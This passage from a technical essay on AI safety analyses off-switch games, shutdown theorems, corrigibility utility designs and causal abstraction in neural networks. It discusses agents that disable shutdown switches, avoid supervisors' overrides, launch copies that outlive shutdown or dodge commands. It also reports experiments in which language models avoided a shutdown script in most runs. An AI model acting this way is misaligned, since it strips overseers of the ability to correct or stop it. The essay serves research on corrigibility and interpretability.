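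Uncertainty does not help if the robot's list of possibilities leaves out the truth. Suppose the action is really worth −10, but the robot considers only +5 and +15, with equal probability. It values acting at 10 and deferring at 10(1 − e), and interprets any press as a mistake. Even a 1% chance of error is enough for it to disable the switch. Ryan Carey has constructed similar counterexamples, in which a misspecified reward model removes the incentive to obey. Soares and colleagues had already raised the concern, using the example of a system designed to maximize people's internal satisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and investigate carefully, but it would still resist people who wanted to stop it from drugging anyone.

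Some re-encodings do not change the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds a first move by Nature, which chooses the action's value and shows it to the human but not the robot. This makes the difference in information explicit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes shutdown a yes-or-no component of every act, and sends the human's command to the robot along with her preferences. A single variable represents both her willingness to shut the robot down and her command, so the model cannot represent a case where she wants to shut the robot down but the command never reaches it.

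### Shutdown games

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, starts from the human's welfare instead of the agent's motives. In his shutdown games, a button can fail to protect the human because the agent ignores it, influences whether she uses it, or leaves copies of itself running. Carey proves that three conditions together prevent harm. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them for the off-switch game:

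- Obedience: if the human says "off", the agent is certain to shut down.
- Vigilance: the human says "off" whenever her information makes shutdown better in expectation than letting the agent continue.
- Caution: the human's expected utility from immediate shutdown is at least zero.

The proof is short in the one-round game. A vigilant human with an obedient agent does at least as well as she would by always shutting it down, and caution ensures that always shutting it down gives her a utility of at least zero. The proof uses vigilance for the step from her information to her instruction and obedience for the steps after that.

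Vigilance is a demanding condition, because the expectations depend on the policy the agent actually follows. If the agent always sends reassuring reports, a vigilant human has to know this and discount them. In Nayebi's example of a human who is not vigilant, continuing is worth −2 and shutdown −1, but she approves every proposal, so even a perfectly corrigible agent leaves her with −2.

Carey's guarantee is robust to a change in what "shutdown" means. Consider an agent that stops on command but leaves behind a copy, which does 20 units of harm. If "shutdown" means that the original program stops, the agent is obedient, but shutdown is worth −20, so caution fails. If it means that every copy stops, the agent is disobedient. The theorem rightly gives no guarantee in either case, because the utility variable covers everything that happens to the human and so includes the harm under both definitions.

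### Actions that people can override

People may also want to correct an agent's individual actions while it keeps running. In 2021 Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt introduced the modified-action Markov decision process, which has one variable for the action the agent chooses and another for the action that takes place. They showed that some common learning algorithms ignore modifications to the agent's actions, while others learn to avoid modifications that reduce their reward.

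For example, a warehouse robot can take a short route worth 10 or a long one worth 8. On half of all days, a supervisor watches the short route and overrides the robot if it goes that way, so it earns nothing. An algorithm that accounts for this values the short route at 5, so it takes the long one and avoids supervision. An algorithm that assumes its choices are always carried out values the short route at 10, so it takes that route and lets the supervisor override it.

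The distinction disappears if the modeller merges the override into the environment. The model becomes an ordinary Markov decision process in which the short route is simply worth 5. Its best policy is still to take the long route, but there is no longer any way to specify an agent that ignores overrides, because the action it chose and the action that took place are no longer separate variables. (Folding the reward function into the state removes safety designs in the same way.)

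Langlois and Everitt's diagram was ambiguous because they drew the agent's policy like an ordinary decision, with an information arrow from the override to the policy. The arrow could mean that the robot knows before choosing whether it will be overridden today, or that it learned in training how often overrides happen. Under the first reading, the robot takes the short route whenever the supervisor is away and earns 9 on average. Under the second, it can earn at most 8 on average.

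Kenton and colleagues removed the ambiguity by using separate variables for the decision and the decision rule. In their model, how overrides work affects the rule, but no arrow runs from an individual override to the decision it modifies. Their agent-discovery algorithm recovers the correct decisions and utilities from this model.

### Adding a request to a theorem about shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that a wide class of agents will try to control their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem. An agent can leave a button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley assumes that:

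- its preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available;
- it prefers higher chances of better outcomes;
- it does not mind swapping outcomes between which it is indifferent;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it does not care in itself whether it has manipulated the button.

The agent reliably prevents the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

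Thorstad objects that the model has no variable for a request to stop. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but prefer dropping it once its owner tells it to. If the model includes a request, an agent that cares about human preferences may object to manipulating the button after someone asks it to stop, which would contradict Thornley's last assumption. The request is also evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. Suppose continuing is worth 10 normally and −1,000 in a catastrophe, and shutdown is worth 0. If a request raises the agent's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%, the expected value of continuing falls from about 9 to about −40, and the agent prefers to stop.

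Thornley's theorem is still true, but it no longer shows that the agent would resist a request. The evidential argument works only if the agent's utility function treats the catastrophe as bad, as in the off-switch game. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to ignore an emphatic warning should defend that assumption, because imperfect alignment is very different from such indifference. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it does not make misspecified goals less likely.

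Experiments on language models show that whether a model allows shutdown depends on what it is told. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them to allow shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. The earlier instructions had not said which action counted as complying.

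Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. Its conclusion depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training leaves an agent equally likely to learn any reward function that would have performed optimally in training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to a state it can keep returning to. If the agent is sufficiently patient, swapping the rewards of these two states turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that does not, so at most half of the reward functions favour shutdown.

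With nine states the agent can return to, the same argument leaves roughly a tenth at most. A modeller could turn one such state into nine by also recording a digit on a clock, without changing the agent's options. Thorstad rejects the equal-probability assumption for a different reason, that trained models generalize. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Learned generalization would also make the number of states less important, because an agent that ignores the clock would give all nine the same reward.

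### When does a trajectory end?

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps until shutdown. Thornley's condition, "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

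Preferences here are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Someone might choose randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No assignment of utilities can represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mints, which would have different utilities. To train this pattern into an agent, engineers reward it less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices, so it has to randomize.

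With further conditions, Thornley proves that POST implies Neutrality+. Roughly, an agent with this property maximizes expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans, as if it were certain that it could not affect when it shuts down. Suppose an agent will make 2 paperclips in a short life and 10 in a long one, each with probability 0.5. It can resist shutdown, which raises the probability of a long life to 0.9 but means making one fewer paperclip in either case. An ordinary maximizer would resist, because its expected total rises from 6 to 8.2. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would not, because resisting leaves it with fewer paperclips at each lifespan.

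Whether Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) rules out resisting shutdown depends on the length of a timestep. Suppose an agent can shut down now with 2 paperclips, or dodge the command for 30 seconds and make 5. If a timestep is a second, the two trajectories have different lengths, so POST forbids the agent from preferring either one. If a timestep is a minute and both shutdowns fall within the same one, the trajectories have the same length, and the agent may reliably dodge the command. With the longer timestep, an agent can therefore satisfy POST and still resist shutdown for up to a minute, in which a fast program can do a lot.

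The result also depends on whose shutdown ends the trajectory. An agent that makes 5 paperclips could first launch a copy that makes 20 more after the original stops. If the trajectory ends when the original stops, launching the copy doesn't change its length, and the agent may prefer to launch it for a total of 25. If the trajectory lasts until the copy stops too, launching the copy makes it longer, so POST rules out that preference. An exact copy is less worrying because it would presumably also be neutral about its own shutdown, but a simpler program that the agent wrote for the same job might not be.

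The coin problem can also return if Neutrality+ gives each length a fixed weight but still uses the results the agent expects given that length. Suppose heads is worth 10 paperclips in a long life and 2 in a short one, tails is worth nothing, and both lengths have equal weight. If the agent just watches the toss, its score is (5 + 1)/2 = 3. If it arranges to be shut down early if and only if the coin lands tails, its score is (10 + 0)/2 = 5.

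Thorstad's main complaint is that performance suffers. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on a version of POST in small gridworlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a life of that length. If one coin is available in a short life and 100 in a long one, an agent that picks the length at random can average 50.5 coins and still get a perfect score, the same as an agent that always delays shutdown and collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley expects deployed agents to have complete preferences and follow Neutrality+ instead of randomizing, but they would still pass up the benefits of a longer life because neutrality requires it.

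*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach by making shutdown the AI's goal. Developers place the AI in a box with a shutdown button outside it. According to an informal theorem in the paper, developers will never build a dangerous AI if four conditions hold: any dangerous AI could also escape the box, capabilities grow without large jumps, an AI that can escape immediately does so and presses the button, and people then stop building stronger AIs.

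The argument represents an AI by a list of its capabilities, and whether the argument's assumptions hold depends on which capabilities are listed. If capability is a single number, it is natural to assume that an AI becomes able to escape before it becomes dangerous. But if hacking and persuasion have separate scores, an AI could become dangerously persuasive before it can hack well enough to escape. The paper notes that developers would have to anticipate every dangerous capability when they design the box.

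### Five utilities instead of one

Nayebi returns to the idea of combining utilities, with five components in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
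4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing what is achievable on a set of other measures.
5. Usefulness: the value of the task, between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these. Nayebi proves that if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy in a one-round game waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. With B = 1, for example, suitable weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Acting without approval scores at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, while waiting scores at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, so the agent always waits.

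This holds whatever the agent and the human know. Garber and colleagues found in 2025 that in ordinary versions of the game, giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait. This doesn't happen to Nayebi's agent because it gets a large reward for waiting. That reward makes the guarantee robust, but also close to an assumption.

The second component has no effect because of how Nayebi defines shutdown. The "shut down" states are all those that result when the agent switches itself off, or when it waits and the human replies "off". The switch counts as working if the agent waiting and the human replying "off" leads to one of these states. By definition it always does, even if the wire is cut and the agent carries on, so the penalty is always zero.

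The theorem is still true, because in this model the only way to disable the switch is to act without approval. But suppose "wait" were split into two actions, one with the switch connected and one with it disconnected. If both counted as waiting, both would earn +1 for deference and no penalty for switch access. The proof would then no longer rule out disconnecting the switch, unless the low-impact measures distinguished the two actions. Defining shutdown independently, for instance as a state in which none of the agent's processes are running, would fix this if the second component had enough weight.

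Nayebi's guarantee depends on the agent being unable to overwrite its reward. Nayebi instead attributes the guarantee to keeping the components separate, and contrasts it with a proof that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain kind. But the weighted sum of the components is itself a single number, and an agent that received only that total would have the same optimal policies. The impossibility proof relies on an action that lets the agent replace all later rewards with a large constant, and a patient enough agent that could do this to the weighted sum would do it.

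Separate components are still useful to engineers, who can train and test them one at a time. Nayebi proves that small errors cause only a limited risk of unsafe behaviour. With the weights above and a smallest nonzero impact penalty of 0.5, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 times the planning error plus four times the modelling error. The paper's abstract describes the modelling error as mean-squared, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any possible history. That is much harder to guarantee for a learned component, which may be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases.

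A further theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create other agents with the same five components. It discounts rewards by a factor γ per round and requires each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward in a round. The margin for low impact is at most the fourth weight, and the largest reward is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi notes a difficulty when γ is at least 1/2 and suggests capping rewards, but the conditions as stated already fail for less patient agents, with γ from 1/9 up to 1/2.

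The length of a round is also the modeller's choice. An agent with γ = 0.05 can satisfy the theorem's condition, but if the modeller divides each round in two, the same rate of discounting gives γ = √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and the theorem no longer applies.

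## When two causal models describe the same system

Dividing each round of a game in two leaves an agent in the same situation, even if a theorem no longer applies. Other changes of variables look just as minor but describe a different situation. To tell these cases apart, a modeller can check whether the old and new models give the same results under interventions as well as without them.

### Intervening and translating in either order

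Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turn this check into a definition. They start with two causal models, each with a list of allowed interventions that usually includes doing nothing. The second model is an exact transformation of the first if two maps connect them. The map τ translates values of the first model's variables into values of the second's, and the map ω translates allowed interventions. For every allowed intervention i on the first model,

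τ(P₁ under do(i)) = P₂ under do(ω(i)),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two models. On the left, the modeller intervenes in the first model and translates the results. On the right, she translates the intervention and carries it out in the second model. She must get the same probabilities either way.

The map on interventions must also be surjective, so that every allowed intervention on the second model corresponds to at least one on the first. It must preserve order too, so if one intervention extends another by setting more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation.

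Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 people voting on a proposition after a campaign that may run either of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarser model records only each group's total and who won. If one can intervene only on the advertisements, the coarser model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. If someone can also bribe the third voter, that intervention has no clear counterpart in the coarser model, which leaves out individual voters.

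The order requirement prevents a less obvious conflict. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the coarser model records only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second intervention adds to the first in the detailed model, but the corresponding interventions in the coarser model, setting the sum to 1 and setting it to 0, contradict each other.

Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the problem with total cholesterol to an inexact transformation, and they prove a condition under which averaging gives an exact one. Suppose a firm has two advertising budgets and sells in two cities. An extra unit of the first budget adds 1 sale in one city and 2 in the other, while an extra unit of the second adds 3 in one city and none in the other. Either unit adds 3 sales in total, so average sales depend on the average budget and not on how the firm splits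 it. Replacing the budgets and sales with their averages is exact if the allowed interventions always set both budgets together, or both cities' sales together.

The theory also fixes the smaller model of the fitness app, which left out the user's activity and made a broken tracker look harmless. That model could not be fixed while noise had to be independent, but Rubenstein and colleagues allow correlated noise. They prove that in a model without loops, a modeller can then drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets. The correlated noise in steps and fitness accounts for the influence of activity, and the model gives the correct expected fitness of 0.5 with the broken tracker.

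### Exact transformations between unrelated models

Beckers and Halpern object that this definition is too weak. In one of their examples, X₁ and X₂ are each 0 or 1, like a switch and a lamp. In the first model, the lamp copies the switch. In the second, neither affects the other. The first model allows only interventions on the switch, and the second allows only interventions that set both to the same value.

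Let τ leave all values unchanged, and let ω translate "turn the switch on" as "turn the switch and the lamp on". Afterwards, the switch and the lamp are both on in either model, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. The models differ on whether the switch controls the lamp, but no allowed intervention reveals this difference. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in which the coarser model has lost a causal link and the transformation is still exact.

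Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in stages:

- A uniform transformation must be exact for every probability distribution over the first model's noise, so a convenient choice of probabilities can't hide a difference. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids this part of the problem by imposing consistency independently of the probabilities.
- In an abstraction, τ must reach every state of the high-level model, and it also determines how interventions translate. To translate do(X=x), take all the low-level states in which X is x and apply τ to them. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which some Y is y, the translation is do(Y=y). Otherwise there is no translation.
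- In a strong abstraction, every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart.
- In a constructive abstraction, the low-level variables also fall into separate clusters, each of which determines one high-level variable. Some low-level variables may be left over.

The switch and lamp example fails at the second stage. Since τ does not change any values, "turn the switch on" can only translate as itself.

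The strictest notions of abstraction exclude some useful models. Physicists can describe an object by its velocity, height and mass, or by its kinetic and potential energy. Any mass is compatible with any pair of energies, so the rule above translates setting the mass into doing nothing in the energy model. But doubling the mass at a given velocity and height doubles both energies. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, although it is an ordinary abstraction if the allowed interventions exclude setting the mass on its own.

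Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice. They conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that sorting variables into clusters always amounts to dropping some variables, merging others and then merging values. These operations don't guarantee a valid abstraction. For example, if X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2, merging the two values of X leaves a model in which X no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3.

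### Testing the button and the coin

In the earlier example, an agent presses a button (D = 1) or doesn't (D = 0) before the toss of a coin that lands heads (H = 1) with probability 0.9. Replacing H with A = D xor H gave the agent an instrumental control incentive on A, although it had none on H. The map from (D, H) to (D, A) is one-to-one and preserves every outcome and every policy's expected utility.

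It also preserves interventions on the button. The states with D = 1 in the first encoding become exactly the states with D = 1 in the second, so do(D=1) in the first translates to do(D=1) in the second. Interventions that set both variables at once also translate.

The trouble starts when someone sets A and leaves D free. The states with A = 0 are "no press, tails" and "press, heads". In the first encoding, these are the states in which H equals D, so keeping A at 0 means making the coin copy the button. A hard intervention, which sets a variable to a fixed value, can do this for some policies but not for all of them:

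| Policy | Result of do(A=0) | Intervention on H with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Always press | Press, heads | do(H=1) |
| Never press | No press, tails | do(H=0) |
| Press half the time | "Press, heads" or "no press, tails", equally often | None |

Rubenstein and colleagues give the general reason for the last row. Any hard intervention other than doing nothing makes at least one variable constant. Here neither D nor H is constant, so no such intervention on them could have produced this result. Doing nothing doesn't produce it either, because the coin would then land heads 90% of the time whether or not the agent pressed.

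So a map can preserve every outcome without preserving interventions, which is why the two encodings led to different conclusions about incentives. The incentive on A came from holding A at the value it would have had without a press, which in the first encoding means interfering with the coin.

The test is symmetrical, so it can't show which encoding is better. In the second encoding, do(H=1) is the strange intervention, because it requires A to be the opposite of D. As before, the reason to prefer H is that the button and the coin are separate devices. To keep A at 0, someone would have to watch the button and adjust the coin to match. If pressing the button flipped the coin over, A would be the variable that the agent couldn't affect, and the second encoding would be the natural one.

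The scoreboard encoding of the rocks-and-diamonds game does worse on this test. It replaces the number of diamonds in the goal area with the points they earn. If the reward parameter for diamonds can vary, "set the diamond points to 1" has no counterpart, because when the parameter is −1 the goal area would have to contain −1 diamonds. The intervention makes sense only if the scoreboard is a physical display that someone could alter separately.

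### Admitting more operations

A modeller who wanted to keep A could add "make the coin copy the button" to the allowed interventions. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 theory permits this. Besides hard interventions, it includes soft ones, which replace a variable's equation with another, and a broader class that edits the existing equations in any way. It limits this freedom by requiring the chosen operations to behave like hard interventions in two respects. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first.

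The operations "the coin copies the button" and "the coin does the opposite of the button" meet both requirements. If they count as the interventions on A, the second encoding becomes an exact transformation of the first. Geiger and colleagues prove more generally that every one-to-one change of variables yields a model that is an exact transformation of the original, given a suitable set of operations. Exactness therefore rules out no one-to-one change of variables if the modeller is free to choose the operations.

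This freedom can determine whether a variable seems to matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, and outputs 1 if both checks have the same result. They describe it in two ways:

| | First internal variable | Second internal variable | Output |
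|---|---|---|---|
| First description | Do inputs 1 and 2 match? | Do inputs 3 and 4 match? | 1 if the two variables are equal |
| Second description | Do inputs 1 and 2 match? | The final answer, computed from all four inputs | Copies the second variable |

The first variable has the same meaning and the same value in both descriptions, but changing it alone reverses the output in the first description and leaves it unchanged in the second. The descriptions are consistent because "changing it alone" refers to a different operation in each. Changing only the first variable in the first description amounts to changing both variables in the second.

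This is a concrete case of the earlier point that a modeller must choose which actions count as setting which variables. To settle whether the first comparison matters, we need to know which changes people can make, or which changes they care about. Observing the circuit's values isn't enough, however long it runs.

### Grounding variables in parts of the system

Constructive abstraction offers a way to choose between A and H if there is a more detailed model to compare them with. It requires each high-level variable to be determined by its own separate set of variables in the detailed model. Suppose that model has one set of variables for the physical state of the button and another for the coin. The first set determines D and the second determines H, so (D, H) meets this requirement. A depends on both sets, including the one that determines D, so (D, A) isn't a constructive abstraction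 of this model.

Without exceptions, this rule would also reject the error in a weather forecast, because the error depends on both the forecast and the weather. But the error can be a legitimate variable if it has its own physical record, such as an entry on the score sheet that determines the forecaster's pay. Setting the error then means changing that entry without changing the forecast or the weather. A could become a legitimate variable in the same way if a lamp displayed it and the agent's pay depended on the lamp.

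Agent-discovery methods need this kind of grounding too. In the actor-critic system, the procedure from *Discovering Agents* requires experiments on an action, a state, a reward and a prediction. But engineers have a program and a record of its training, with an enormous number of weights and intermediate results. Before they can test, for example, whether the actor's policy changes if the reward works differently, someone has to specify which of those numbers to edit and how.

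In an exact transformation, every intervention in the small model must correspond to an edit that engineers could make in the large one (the surjectivity condition). Different edits that count as the same intervention must also have the same effects when translated into the small model's variables. Otherwise, the procedure might find an agent when engineers change the reward program but no agent when they produce the same rewards by changing the environment. Studies of total cholesterol gave conflicting results for a similar reason, because their diets raised different kinds of cholesterol. The procedure assumes that somebody has already found variables that meet both conditions.

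The requirement leads to a regress. The small model is good if it is an exact transformation of a larger one, but somebody also chose the larger model's variables, and its interventions need grounding too. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that there is no such thing as a correct model, only models that are consistent with one another.

In practice, people stop at a model whose interventions they already trust, such as a well-tested physical theory or a program's own instructions. Software is particularly suitable because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and change the variables inside a neural network with perfect precision, which nobody can do for the weather or an economy. But this grounds only the variables inside the program. Grounding a variable like "the user's opinions" would require a more detailed model of the user, and nobody has one whose interventions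 can be trusted in the same way.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Even when we have complete access to the low-level model, a sufficiently flexible map can make a system look like an implementation of almost anything. Philosophers of mind have known a version of this problem for decades. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's states. After a series of "triviality arguments", many philosophers concluded that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have distinct parts with the right causal relations between them.

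Researchers who study neural networks test causal relations directly. To test whether a network implements the circuit above, they run it on one input, the base, and replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, the source. If that part stores whether inputs 1 and 2 match, the network's output should change exactly as the circuit's would under the same replacement. The share of cases in which the network's output matches the circuit's is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

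A single artificial neuron rarely stores a whole concept, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a one-to-one function that rewrites the activations (the numbers inside the network) in new coordinates. They replace the values of some coordinates and map everything back. Distributed alignment search, a common method, adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's, so the coordinates are chosen to make the test succeed.

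Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer of the network.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
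4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The researchers prove that the second almost always holds for a newly initialized transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

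Roughly, the theorem holds because the activations identify the input, which lets an unrestricted map treat each input separately. For every combination of base and source inputs, the map can send the mixed coordinates to whichever activations produce the output the algorithm requires. The theorem covers only the replacements researchers normally use, in which the new values come from running the network on real inputs or from earlier replacements of this kind.

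The result matters for claims about agency. A network that plays a game well might match both an algorithm that plans ahead and a huge table of moves with the same outputs. If both matches are perfect, neither shows that the network plans.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps. Their first task was a version of the circuit in which each input is a list of four numbers. They used a small three-layer network and compared three types of map: an identity map that leaves the activations unchanged, a linear map that essentially rotates them, and a flexible non-linear map.

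With non-linear maps, the network matched the expected algorithm nearly perfectly in every layer. With linear maps, it matched well in the early layers but much less well in the third, so the linear results alone might suggest that the early layers do the comparing. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights. For one algorithm, which first copied the whole of the first input, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. The researchers attribute this to the maps still not being flexible enough.

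The second task used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the answer by checking whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but a sufficiently complex map matched the algorithm to it nearly perfectly from the start.

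These networks violate the fifth condition, since they can't do the task. In such cases the map supplies the ability that the network lacks.

### Which maps to allow

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only after full training, as one would hope from a valid test. But the restriction assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they can't justify this formally. They recommend deciding case by case whether to restrict the maps. If linearity isn't plausible for a given concept, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

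Another response is to test the map on new cases. The theorem's map is an extreme form of overfitting, since it needs perfect information about every hidden state. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. That counts against the map, because a map that correctly identifies where the network stores the order of the names should work for any names. Geiger and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that which maps to admit is best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. Testing on new cases is not a complete safeguard, though, because the learned maps did work on unseen sentences when the names were familiar.

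Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron added to an English language model. The neuron registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

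Suppose, with invented numbers, that the idle neuron has the value −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman", and that the verb direction has the value −1 for both, where negative means singular. A map can rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to their sum and the other to their difference. If we replace the "sum" coordinate of a sentence about a man with that of a sentence about a woman and then rotate back, the verb direction is 2, and the model outputs "are" instead of "is". This suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb, although by construction it does not.

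The researchers used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations to find features of this kind in real language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of a network.

Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. After an earlier paper described similar illusions, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using directions that are inactive in normal operation doesn't necessarily make an intervention flawed. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to control the network, since the verb does change, but less convincing if the aim is to learn how the network chooses verbs by itself. In the imagined model, deleting the extra neuron would show that the map depends on something the model doesn't use, because the model would write exactly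 as before but the map would stop working. Real networks rarely have a direction that is so clearly idle, so researchers need independent evidence that the network uses the connection when nobody is intervening.

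## Attempts to derive the variables instead of choosing them

Exact transformations compare models that somebody has already built, so a person still has to choose the first list of variables. Some researchers have tried to remove this step by deriving the variables from data, or from what different observers would have to agree on. Sceptics, including some who study the insides of neural networks, reply that causal variables are irreducibly subjective and that defining them comes before causal inference. On this view, a method that seems to discover variables has only moved the choice elsewhere, perhaps to the format of the data or to the constraints that the variables must satisfy. We can test this claim by checking what each method still takes as given.

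### Factoring a set of worlds

Programs that infer causal graphs from data start with a list of variables and the probabilities of their values. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this cheating. In a talk transcribed in MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he says that the words "given a collection of variables" hide a lot of the work. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he starts instead with a finite set of worlds and a probability for each, and considers every variable definable on that set.

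A variable here is just a way of sorting worlds into groups, so renaming its values changes nothing. A factorization is a set of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values fits exactly one world. Each factor must have at least two possible values. If the worlds are the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, there are four factorizations:

- the first bit and the second bit;
- the first bit and whether the bits match;
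- the second bit and whether the bits match;
- a single factor with four values, one for each world.

A set of eight worlds has 1,681 factorizations, and a set of sixteen has over 180 billion. Miller's two weather vocabularies are two of the 1,681 ways to factor eight kinds of weather.

Given a factorization, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. A variable X comes before a variable Y if Y's history contains all of X's history and at least one other factor.

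Garrabrant illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. The factors are the cells' starting states. A cell's state after one step depends on the starting states of that cell and its eight neighbours, so its history contains nine factors. The history of the cell's state after two steps contains 25 factors, including those nine, so the earlier state comes before the later one, matching the order of the steps.

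A variable that comes "before" another by this definition depends on fewer basic facts, but it doesn't necessarily cause the other. Suppose one forecaster has the readings of three rain gauges, and another has the same three readings and seven more. The first forecaster's information comes before the second's, even if the first got it by telephoning the second.

### Inferring an order from two bits

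Nobody knows the right factorization in advance, so Garrabrant considers every factored set that could lie behind the data, including those with more worlds than anyone can observe. He accepts a conclusion about order only if it holds in every factored set that matches the observed pattern of independence.

Suppose the four bit pairs have these probabilities:

| | Second bit (Y) is 0 | Second bit (Y) is 1 |
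|---|---|---|
| First bit (X) is 0 | 1% | 9% |
| First bit (X) is 1 | 81% | 9% |

The two bits are dependent, because Y equals 1 in 90% of cases (9/10) when X is 0, but in only 10% (9/90) when X is 1. We can't determine the order from a causal graph of X and Y alone, because X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or something else might cause both.

But X is independent of Z = X xor Y, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Z is 0 in 1/10 = 10% of cases when X is 0, and in 9/90 = 10% when X is 1. The order follows from this in four steps:

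1. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common.
2. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X, so each factor in X's history must be in Y's history or Z's. By step 1 it can't be in Z's, so Y's history contains all of X's.
3. By the same reasoning, with X and Z swapped, Y's history contains all of Z's.
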